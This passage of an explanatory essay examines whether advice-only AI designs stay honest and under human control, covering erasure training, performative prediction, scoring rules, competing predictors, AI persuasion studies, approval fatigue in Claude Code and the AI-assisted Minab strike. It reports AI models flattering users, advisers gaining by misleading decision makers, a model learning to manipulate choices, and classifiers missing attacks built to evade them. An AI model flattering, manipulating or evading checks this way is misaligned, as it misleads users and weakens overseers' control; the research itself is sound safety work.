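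The guarantee covers only questions that the draw could have selected. If a machine can score 600 of Alice's 1,000 questions, the AI might learn to recognise the other 400 and answer them differently. These would tend to be questions about intentions, values and distant consequences, where people are least likely to notice a misleading answer. Training the AI on historical records first has a similar drawback, because old questions look different from new ones.

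### Assistants that people score after reading

Most current assistants learn from the ratings of people who have read their answers, which is the kind of learning that erasure was meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues cite sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them, as a current example of misalignment, and note that it can harm vulnerable people by endorsing dangerous beliefs or plans.

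In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days because it was excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had weakened the reward that previously kept flattery in check. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for a flattering model, but users tend to like agreement, so a system that learns from their ratings will learn to agree with them even without any plan to manipulate anyone.

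Suppose Alice shows an assistant her business plan. A frank assessment would earn an average rating of 0.6 and a flattering one 0.8, so training on ratings favours flattery. Under erasure, a machine would instead compare the assistant's text with an assessment that experts wrote without seeing it. Whether Alice liked the text would not affect the score, though the assistant would still learn to flatter if the experts did. Developers have a reason to prefer ratings, because they are cheap and available for every kind of question, while an expert assessment might take hours.

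### An experiment that could show the incentive is absent

An AI may score well because it had no opportunity to steer its readers, so a good score does not show that it has no incentive to. A direct experiment would change only how readers react.

Researchers could build a simulated market whose traders respond to the wording of a forecast as well as to the number. A confident tone would make them buy in one version and sell in the other. If nobody read the forecast, the price would be the same in both. The AI would know which version it was in, and could choose between wordings that would be equally accurate if nobody read them. If it had no incentive to steer its readers, it would choose the same wording in both versions.

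The researchers would also need to show that the AI could have manipulated the traders. They could train a second copy on scores given after the traders had read its forecasts, and check that this copy adapts its tone. They could then let people read 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the first copy's erased answers. By the λ calculation, any leak gives an AI that understands its score a reason to adapt, so if the first copy changed its tone at this point, that would suggest the leak had created a new incentive. The researchers could also test for goals that extend beyond a single question by letting some answers make later questions easier.

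If 30,000 answers contained no manipulation, the researchers could be about 95% confident that the rate of manipulation was below 1 in 10,000. They would have to repeat the experiment for each new model. They would also have to choose the scored cases after the model had answered, since a model that recognised the market as a test of manipulation might behave well only there.

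## Whether an answer computed for an unread world is any use once read

Suppose erasure works perfectly and the AI has no reason to steer anyone. It then gives an honest forecast of a world in which nobody reads the forecast, but its users live in a world where somebody has. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes the outcome it describes. The term comes from the study of language, where a performative sentence, such as a promise, performs an act instead of describing one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts.

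### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the problem in a small experiment. They invented 26 companies and trained an AI to predict their profits under erasure. If nobody saw the forecast, company 1 earned 25, company 2 earned 24, and so on down to company 26, which earned nothing. If people did see it, investors and customers reacted. Write b for the profit without an announcement and p for the forecast. The profit after an announcement was

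0.7b + 0.6p

The AI was a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It took a company's number as input, predicted the company's profit, and learned only from the erased cases. Its squared error fell to zero in those cases but never came close to zero in the cases where people read the forecast.

A fully trained AI forecasts b, so the announced company earns 1.3b, which is 0.3b more than forecast. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error is about 19. More training can't reduce this error, because the AI already gives the right answer to the question it was trained to answer.

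Take the company that would earn 6 if nobody announced anything. The AI says 6, and the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. If the users notice the error and publish 7.8 instead, the profit rises again, to 8.88. The corrections get smaller each time and end at the forecast that satisfies

p = 4.2 + 0.6p

which is 10.5. This is the only self-consistent answer.

| Published forecast | Profit if nobody had read it | Profit after people read it | Error after people read it |
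|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.80 | 1.80 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.50 | 0 |

### When the gap matters

The gap disappears if reading the forecast can't affect the outcome, as with a comet's position. It is also negligible if Alice keeps a share-price forecast to herself and trades too little to move the market.

An answer computed for a world where no one reads it is sometimes the one people need. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. Suppose a patient has a 30% risk of a stroke without medicine and a 10% risk with it. If the doctor says 30%, the patient is persuaded to take the medicine, and the risk falls to 10%. The forecast no longer matches the patient's risk, but it gave the patient a reason to act. If the doctor had said 10%, the patient might have skipped the medicine, and the risk would have stayed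 at 30%.

A ranking can also stay correct after people react to the forecasts. In the experiment, announcing an honest forecast multiplies any company's profit by 1.3, so if users publish all 26 forecasts, the best company is still the best. But if they publish only the forecast for a company that would otherwise earn 6, it earns 7.8 and overtakes the one that earns 7.

The gap does more damage when people have to plan for what will happen. If the company's managers set aside tax for a profit of 6, they will have too little when it earns 7.8. In some cases an answer computed for an unread world is worse than no answer. An AI might correctly predict that a certain road will be clear if nobody reads the forecast. Every driver who reads it then takes that road and gets stuck in traffic.

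People may adapt even to forecasts that have no basis. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants faced the same choice five times and, after each round, saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. The AI followed a fixed policy and learned nothing during the task, but the participants adapted to it, and arbitrary predictions became self-fulfilling. An observer could easily have thought the AI was good at predicting people. Erased cases would correct this impression, since nobody can adapt to a forecast they haven't seen.

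### Scoring the forecast after people have read it

One way to get the answer 10.5 is to give up erasure and score the AI on what happens after publication. This works for the company, because 10.5 is the only forecast with no error, but it works less well for probabilities, because squared error rewards the AI for making the outcome more certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues calculated limits on how dishonest the best-scoring forecast can be. Suppose that moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the real probability by at most L points. Let p be the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event under squared error, and f(p) the real probability once people have read it. Then

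|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5| ≤ L/2

If L is below 1, there is exactly one self-consistent answer p*, and

|p − p*| ≤ L / (2(1 − L))

If L is 0.2, the forecast is wrong by at most 10 percentage points and differs from the self-consistent answer by at most 12.5.

For example, suppose the self-consistent answer is 0.7 and each point added to the forecast raises the real probability by 0.2 points. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21. A forecast of 0.767 raises the real probability to 0.713 and lowers the expected loss to about 0.207. The AI therefore exaggerates by about 5 points and makes the event slightly more likely.

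In simulations of yes-or-no forecasts, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit whenever L was 0.5 or less. With five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the errors were usually well below the limit but still substantial. Oesterheld and colleagues describe errors of more than 5 to 10% as common.

The consequences can be much worse when people react strongly. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs. If the AI announces a probability p, the real probability becomes

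f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but none of them scores best. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the real probability of a run becomes 0.946 and the AI's expected loss is 0.054. A forecast of 0.1 would have an expected loss of 0.09, so an AI that understood this score would start the bank run by announcing that it was certain.

For yes-or-no questions, designers can make the errors as small as they like with a specially built scoring rule, but the rule has to weight accuracy far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. In Oesterheld and colleagues' construction, with L equal to 1 and an allowed error of 0.7 percentage points, accuracy near 2/3 counts about 130,000 times as much as accuracy near 1/2. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. For questions with three or more outcomes,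 no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small.

Other training methods do lead to self-consistent answers. They adjust each forecast towards the observed result without giving the AI credit for changing that result, much as the users corrected 6 to 7.8 and then to 8.88. Where there are several self-consistent answers, the starting point determines which one the method reaches. In the bank example, repeated corrections starting from 0.5 end at 0.1, and those starting from 0.7 end at 0.9. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts of social events can always be found efficiently, however people react to them. The paper also shows that these forecasts are often undesirable, just as a forecast of 0.9 for the bank run would be disastrous despite being accurate.

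### A start-up with three accurate forecasts

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that an answer computed as if no one would read it describes the wrong world. People who ask a question know they will read the answer, so they were never in the world it describes. People ask questions in order to be influenced, so Heitzig doesn't want to prevent the answer from influencing them. He worries that when several answers would each come true once read, the AI gets to pick one.

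In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an AI how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A confident forecast brings in money and effort, and a bleak one drives them away. If the AI announces a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the actual probability becomes the one announced. The 0.8 forecast is unstable, though, because repeatedly correcting a slightly higher or lower forecast would move it further from 0.8.

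In a worked version of the example, the probability is 0.4 if the AI gives no answer, so an AI under erasure would say 0.4. Once the founder and her investors read that answer, the probability falls to 0.31 and the answer is no longer accurate.

The self-consistent answers have a different problem. Whichever of the three the AI announces will affect whether the start-up succeeds, and the founder's question gives no basis for choosing among them. Squared error doesn't favor 0.1 or 0.9 over the other, because both have an expected loss of 0.09. An AI with even a slight preference about whether the start-up succeeds could therefore act on it without losing any accuracy.

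### Answering with a set

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the AI report a set of probabilities, which it builds up by a fixed procedure:

1. Estimate the probability of success if the AI refuses to answer. For the start-up this is 0.4, which becomes the first number in the set.
2. Estimate what would happen if the AI announced 0.4. The result is 0.31, so add 0.31.
3. A reader could now believe 0.4, 0.31 or both. Estimate what would happen in each case, and add the results.
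4. Continue until nothing a reader could believe leads to a probability outside the set.

The procedure may need infinitely many steps, but Heitzig shows that a computer can approximate its result as closely as users want in finitely many. Readers can't make the finished set false, because whatever part of it they believe and act on, the resulting probability is also in the set. It is the smallest set with this property in which every number could come about, so the AI has nothing left to choose. If reading the answer makes no difference, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

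The same idea gives a useful answer for the company that would earn 6. Heitzig proves that if the AI has to report an unbroken range, the range normally runs from the result without an answer to the self-consistent answer that repeated correction would reach. The proof assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the result, and that announcing a range never leads to a result outside those that announcing its individual numbers would produce. The AI would therefore report a profit between 6, the unread answer, and 10.5, the self-consistent one, and the company can tell from the width of the range how much publication matters.

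The founder's answer is less satisfactory. Heitzig assumes that a vague forecast unsettles her, which pulls the probability back towards 0.4. The smallest set then contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and a few scattered numbers up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because corrections that start from 0.4 never reach them. She therefore does not learn that a confident forecast would also have come true. Heitzig's second version includes every self-consistent answer, but it runs from 0.10 to 0.90, which is too wide to help with most decisions. The designers have to choose between the two versions, but they can do so before anyone asks a question.

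The method also depends on the AI's estimates of what would happen after answers it never gives. People can compare only the answer it gave with what happened, and Heitzig leaves open how to train the other estimates. Occasional erasures would help with the first step, because they show what happens when nobody gets an answer.

### Treating a released forecast as an outside action

Bengio and colleagues have their predictor treat each announcement as an intervention, meaning an action imposed from outside, and leave the surrounding software (the scaffold) to decide which forecast to release. Suppose the predictor is asked what would happen if a profit forecast of 10.5 were announced. If it treated the forecast as evidence, it might conclude that the company had sold a lot last year, since good sales would explain a high forecast. An intervention provides no evidence about last year's sales,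 so the predictor considers only how investors would react. For each possible announcement, the question of what would happen next has one right answer, even if several different forecasts would come true if announced.

The scaffold then looks for a probability q that the predictor would still give after taking its release into account:

q = Q(y | do(release q))

Here Q is the predictor's probability for the event y, and "do" marks an intervention. In the start-up example, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all satisfy the equation. The scaffold chooses among such answers by written criteria that people can inspect, which may include preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm.

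There may also be no answer that stays correct once people read it. Suppose people avoid a bar whenever the forecast gives it at least a 50% chance of being crowded, so that the real chance is 10% after a forecast of 50% or more and 90% after any lower forecast. Every forecast is then wrong. In such cases the scaffold can release the answer with the smallest error, which here is about 50% and is off by 40 percentage points.

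For the bank, a preference for less harm would lead the scaffold to announce 0.1, which is accurate and helps prevent the run. This is a decision about the bank's future, but people wrote the rule behind it and can change that rule. The approach is harder to defend when people disagree about what counts as harm, as in an election where a forecast helps whichever candidate it favours. Announcing a range would at least avoid favouring a candidate. Heitzig suggests the set-building procedure as a rule for the scaffold, but notes that the scaffold releases one answer while the procedure produces a set.

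### Advice about options that nobody tries

People choosing between several options could ask for a separate forecast for each one, such as how likely a patient is to recover if the doctor gives treatment A. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that such a forecast can't change the outcome it predicts by changing the doctor's decision, because it already assumes a decision. But the forecasts together still influence which treatment the doctor gives, and nobody observes what the other treatment would have done.

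Suppose treatment A has a true success rate of 0.8 and treatment B a rate of 0.05. The doctor always gives the treatment with the better forecast, and the adviser's loss is the squared error of the forecast for that treatment. If the adviser is honest, the doctor gives A and the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the adviser instead reports a success rate of 0 for A, the doctor gives B and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

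The adviser therefore gains by lying, and the patient's chance of recovery falls from 80% to 5%. The adviser's record will look excellent, because its forecasts for B are accurate and nobody tests the lie about A. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes being right about the action people take from being right about the actions they don't take.

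A better proper scoring rule would not solve the problem. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure honest advice from a single adviser.

Adding more forecasters to a market does not remove the incentive either. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which forecasters predict the result of each option and nobody scores the predictions for options not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is 1/3.

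The market pays forecasters for improving on the previous forecast. If the last forecaster reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the forecaster earns nothing because they did not improve the forecast for wind. If they correct the figure for solar but falsely claim that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse option, and they expect to earn 2/9. Knowing something useful about the worse option therefore gives the forecaster a reason to mislead the company into choosing it.

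Erasure would remove the incentive to lie about the treatments, but a machine could check the forecast for B only if doctors sometimes gave B after an erasure. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats the known remedies as ways to score advice against results that either don't depend on the advice or cover all the options.

### Sometimes choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market rewards honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being the one people choose. The same is true in nearly all cases for a single adviser. The decision maker must also divide each score by the probability of choosing the option. If π(a) is the probability of choosing option a, the expected loss is

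Σ π(a) × loss(a) / π(a) = Σ loss(a)

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser gains nothing by changing them. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. If some questions are less likely to be marked than others, students will neglect them unless the assistant gives those questions correspondingly more weight.

Suppose the doctor gives the treatment with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time:

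| How the doctor scores the adviser | Expected loss if honest | Expected loss if it calls A hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.159 | 0.055 |
| Squared error divided by the treatment's probability | 0.208 | 0.848 |

Random choice alone doesn't help, because the doctor rarely tests the lie. With the division, the adviser does much better by being honest.

Keeping the adviser honest this way harms some patients. Of 1,000 patients, about ten would receive B even though the doctor knows that A is better, and seven or eight of them would fail to recover as a result. In the comet example, the laser's crew would sometimes have to hold its fire. The decision maker can make the bad choice as rare as they like, but as Hudson points out, an AI that learns from examples then needs correspondingly more of them. People may also be unwilling to carry out a terrible option when the random draw selects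 it, and an adviser that predicts they will refuse has no reason to be honest about that option.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding the random choice by forecasting a proxy instead of the final result. For the two treatments, the proxy might be a laboratory test of both drugs on the patient's cells, which doctors can run before choosing. The adviser would then have a reason to forecast the test results accurately, but those forecasts are useful only as far as the test predicts recovery.

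Another option is to ask the adviser only for a recommendation and reward it according to the result. If it receives 1 point whenever the patient recovers, it expects 0.8 points for recommending A and 0.05 for recommending B. Chen and colleagues show that this kind of reward works for a broad class of preferences, and the doctor can always follow the advice. But the designers have to define what they want, and the AI's score now depends on the outcome. The AI could also gain by influencing how doctors record recovery, which is the kind of incentive that advice-only designs are supposed to remove.

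### Two predictors with opposite scores

Hudson avoids both random choice and rewards for particular outcomes by using two predictors. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's, so their scores add up to zero. Steering the doctor towards a case that is easy to predict helps both predictors equally, so neither gains from it.

In one version, the doctor believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each treatment and gives the treatment that then looks best. If both predictors correctly report 0.05 for B, their expected scores depend on what they say about A:

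| First predictor on A | Second predictor on A | Treatment given | First predictor's score | Second predictor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | A | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | B | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors call A hopeless, the doctor gives B. But either predictor can gain 0.64 by telling the truth instead, because the doctor then gives A, which exposes the other predictor's lie. Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If both claim that B has a success rate of 0.9, the doctor gives B, and either predictor can gain about 0.72 by reporting the true rate of 0.05.

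Hudson proves that in every stable outcome of this competition, the doctor chooses the best option and both predictors are honest about it. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind achieves that result. Honest advice about choices is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, so designers would have to build in the competition.

The incentive is weaker for options that nobody takes. A predictor could report 0.1 for B instead of 0.05 without losing anything, since the doctor will give A anyway. If people need accurate forecasts for other options too, they can sometimes choose at random among only the options they would accept. With a single adviser, they would have to give even terrible options some chance of being chosen.

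The options also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to go to for lunch. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy the meal might lead the professor to order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. Asking about every dish at every restaurant avoids this but creates a long list. Hudson shows that the predictors can narrow the list by comparing one half with the other, so 1,024 options need only ten comparisons.

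Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Without the competition, the model learned to influence the choice. Its predictions became more accurate for the action taken but less accurate for the actions overall, and its user's results stopped improving early in training. With the competition, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. In a second test, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Making two slightly different predictions from the same model compete removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training in which the model's predictions couldn't affect the choice.

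The main proof assumes that both predictors have the same information. If they don't, a predictor can again gain by steering the doctor's decision. Suppose A has a success rate of 0.8 and B a rate of 0.78, but the second predictor wrongly puts B's rate at 0.5. An honest first predictor would score zero, because the doctor would give A and both forecasts for A would be equally good. If it reports 0.81 for B instead, the doctor gives B, and it gains about 0.078 from the second predictor's error. The patient's chance of success falls by only 2 percentage points here, but the loss could be larger if the second predictor were more badly wrong. Hudson's simulations with differing predictions did not produce this kind of dishonesty, but a general proof is left for future work.

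Using two copies of the same model makes it more likely that they know the same things, but each copy may then assume that the other will do whatever it does. If so, each expects a score of zero whether they both tell the same lie or both tell the truth, and the competition gives neither a reason to tell the truth.

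## Whether people can judge the advice and keep the decision

Even an AI adviser with every reason to be honest can be wrong, and the people who make the decision are supposed to catch its mistakes. Whether they do depends on how closely they read the advice, how well they judge it, and whether anyone still asks them to decide.

### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The researchers paid 76,977 adults in the UK to discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a fixed position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

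In the last of the three experiments, the most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by almost 12 points. In the first experiment, which used an earlier GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Conversation was more persuasive than a single 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, so one message still had about two-thirds of the effect. An adviser that sends a single text and never replies, as in the erasure design, would therefore lose only part of this influence, while one that can send only a pair of coordinates would lose nearly all of it.

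The models did best when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. What moved people was mostly the number of checkable claims, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate:

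| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o, compared with its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| An instruction to invent facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

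Telling the model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. But the false claims did not significantly reduce its influence either, which suggests that participants did little to separate true claims from false ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would move the average person by about 16 points, and people who began by disagreeing by about 26. It would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation. A reader who wanted to check all 22 in nine minutes would have about 25 seconds for each.

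These participants had nothing to lose by being wrong, and most of the questions were about political opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong. The experiments therefore measure how far people's views move, not how often they make bad decisions. The models were also instructed to persuade, which an advice-only system would not be. If erasure or consequence-invariant training works as intended, the adviser has no incentive to add claims for persuasive effect. The result about readers still applies, because a long, sincere answer with a few errors looks much the same to them as one written to persuade.

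It is harder to predict how persuasive a superhuman adviser could be. Among the models tested, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with only about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Differences in later training mattered more, and nobody knows at what point human resistance would limit further gains. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI already does better than experienced human persuaders, so the persuasiveness of the best human advocates is no longer a guide to how much influence a reader might have to resist.

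### Giving up the judgement

People can also hand over a decision when nobody has told the AI to influence them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, for signs that a conversation could weaken the user's own judgement. In some conversations, the assistant gave a definitive moral verdict on someone after hearing only one side. In others, it wrote a complete personal message about something that mattered to the user, who then appeared to send it word for word.

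Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, so a service with ten million conversations a day could have up to 10,000 of them daily. The rate was substantially higher when people asked about relationships and other personal matters, and it rose during the study.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential for harm. That fits what developers have found about flattery, and it means they can't rely on users' complaints to find the problem. But the study measures only potential, and a conversation log doesn't record what someone did afterwards or would have done without the assistant. For example, a person who sends a scripted apology may have thought about it for a day first.

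The scripted messages are the most awkward finding for the human decision step. The assistant only wrote text and a person chose to send it, so the design was formally followed. But a message sent unchanged has the same effect as one the assistant sent itself. This problem does not depend on how capable the AI is. People copied text from present-day assistants about their own relationships, which they knew far more about than the AI did. It would be surprising if they were more independent when the adviser plainly knew more than they did.

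### A dangerous command among the safe ones

Coding agents offer the best measurements of what people do when software asks for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself. To find out whether people notice the unsafe ones, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through the session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The same commands went to a classifier, an AI system that decides whether to let an action through.

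The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. From the overlaps that Anthropic gives, the full result can be worked out:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. A second check adds little if it misses the same commands as the first, and the testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, an even lower rate than on the rest.

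Testers also became less attentive during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Fewer requests would help somewhat, but testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how weak this filter is. If a reviewer sees 1,000 proposals, 50 of them harmful, and approves 97% of the good ones and 86.4% of the harmful ones, about 965 go ahead. Of those, 43 are harmful, so the harmful share falls only from 5% to 4.5%.

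Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was removing the requests, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working on somebody else's code in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

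The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of single commands. Plans come up less often, and they concern what to build, which users have opinions about. The 39% figure is the most encouraging one for advice-only systems, whose output is much more like a plan than a command. But it doesn't show that people reject the right plans. A user may reject one plan because it uses the wrong programming language and approve the next one, which has a security hole.

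The experiment mainly tested attention, because the dangerous commands were obvious enough that anyone who read them carefully should have stopped them. With a superhuman adviser, people might also pay full attention and still not see what was wrong. The 13.6% is a finding about people, so it probably carries over to better advisers. The classifier's 89% applies to present systems, and it might rise as classifiers improve or fall as the systems they check become better at hiding things. In a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier at first missed 12% of attacks designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

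### Twice the work for the same reviewers

Readers also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the shared code.

Output did double after about nine months of using the tools, and the share of changes that somebody later reversed did not rise. Developers under such an order might have split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count, so the researchers checked the size of each change. The median size had grown from 35 lines to 61. After their AI-written changes, developers also did not open fixes more often than they opened new features.

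The estimates imply about 77% more pull requests and 125% more changed lines per developer each month at the level of AI use in April 2026. Active days per developer rose by only 8%, from 14.1 to 15.2, while the share of activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%. If these developers review one another's code, each has about twice as many lines to read per active day as before.

The rate of reversals may have stayed steady because the reviewers coped, because the AI's code was good enough to need less review, or because the reviewers missed more faults that nobody has found yet. The study can't fully separate these explanations, because people reverse a change only after they notice a problem with it. They notice a broken payment page within hours, but may not notice a security weakness for years.

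This is good evidence that current AI systems can double the volume of advice without a visible drop in quality, at least in a field where tests and users quickly expose many mistakes. We can infer little from it about an AI that advises on school reform, or about one capable enough to produce flaws that only show up later.

### The school in Minab

People who review targets in war face the same pressure, with much worse consequences and far less public information. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System. Maven is Palantir's software for combining satellite images, radar and other intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that Maven identified which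 unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed how to strike it, including which weapons to use.

One of the places hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

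In none of the main accounts did the software order or launch the strike. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, though this was his assessment, not a finding. The dispute is about how much that person really decided.

In the first account, the causes were human error and old data. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to ordinary human error in wartime. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that the school stood inside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and that the compound had probably been on a list of targets compiled over decades. Analysts had missed, or failed to record,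 public information about the school and satellite images that showed new walls and a separate entrance. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, because software could have found the school by comparing old and new images or searching the internet.

Later reports give the software a larger role. Bloomberg's sources, whom EconoTimes describes as people involved in the internal review, agreed that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. But they said Maven then recommended it for the first day of the campaign, and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier wars. The specialists who assess the risk to civilians did not examine the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

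In a third account, the software gave the right warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for the sake of "expediency". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also had a note saying the site was a school, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets.

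These accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. An out-of-date record could have gone into Maven, come out as a recommendation, and passed a reviewer who trusted the system and skipped the alert. An official similarly told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the failures went back years and involved several layers. The later reports deserve somewhat more weight on Maven's role because they rely on people close to the review rather than on general knowledge of how targeting works. But nearly all the sources are anonymous, and many belong to organisations that might share the blame.

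Several of the most important facts are not established. The Pentagon's investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by November 26. It is not publicly known how long anyone spent on this site, whether the person who approved the strike saw the alerts, or whether the site would have been hit on the first day without Maven's recommendation. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's Claude, which was used with Maven to help identify points of interest, had anything to do with this target.

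The pace of the campaign also leaves it unclear whether people could judge the AI's advice. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people shared the work, and Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally have checked each planned target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for review is now extremely short and that mistakes will follow.

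On any of these accounts, removing the AI's incentive to mislead would have made no difference, because nobody has suggested that the software was trying to steer its users. The advice was wrong because the records were wrong, and the human decision was the last chance to notice. A superhuman adviser would probably not have made this mistake, but people failed to make an easy check, which is a poor sign for the harder checks that such an adviser's plans would need.

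Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Without such checks, a military can't tell if its tools make things better or worse. Evidence from earlier operations is scarce and not encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced harm to civilians.

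AI advice did help in another part of the same war. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports a general's estimate that AI cut the time needed to get a threat warning to an aircraft's crew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The crew can act on a warning without much checking, because an unnecessary change of course usually does little harm, while failing to avoid a missile can destroy the aircraft. But a strike made on bad advice can't be undone, so people need to take the most time over decisions to strike, and Maven made those decisions faster.

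### Whether competition leaves the decision with people

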